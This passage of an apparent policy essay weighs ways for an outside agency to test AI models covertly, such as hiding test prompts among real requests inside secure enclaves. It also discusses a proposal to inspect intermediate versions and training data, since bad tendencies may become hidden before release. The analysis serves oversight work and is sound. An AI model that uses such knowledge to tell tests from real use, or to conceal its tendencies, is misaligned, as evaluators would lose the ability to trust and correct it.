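Both kinds of secrecy would be possible if the developer ran its ordinary service in enclaves that hid every customer's prompts. The agency could then mix its questions with real requests, and neither the developer nor the model could easily pick them out. The attestation would also show that the agency was testing the deployed version. The developer would need secure hardware for its entire commercial service, however, and it could not monitor requests for misuse unless it moved its filters inside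 the enclaves.

Apollo proposes looking for evidence that doesn't depend on fooling the finished model. It wants outside evaluators to examine intermediate versions, training data and the developer's response to warning signs, because bad tendencies may appear during training and become hidden before release. Apollo hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the proposal, but the reasoning is sound. An international agency would have difficulty getting access, because training records contain some of a developer's most valuable secrets. A developer that won't show its weights to a rival state's institute is unlikely to share its training records with it.
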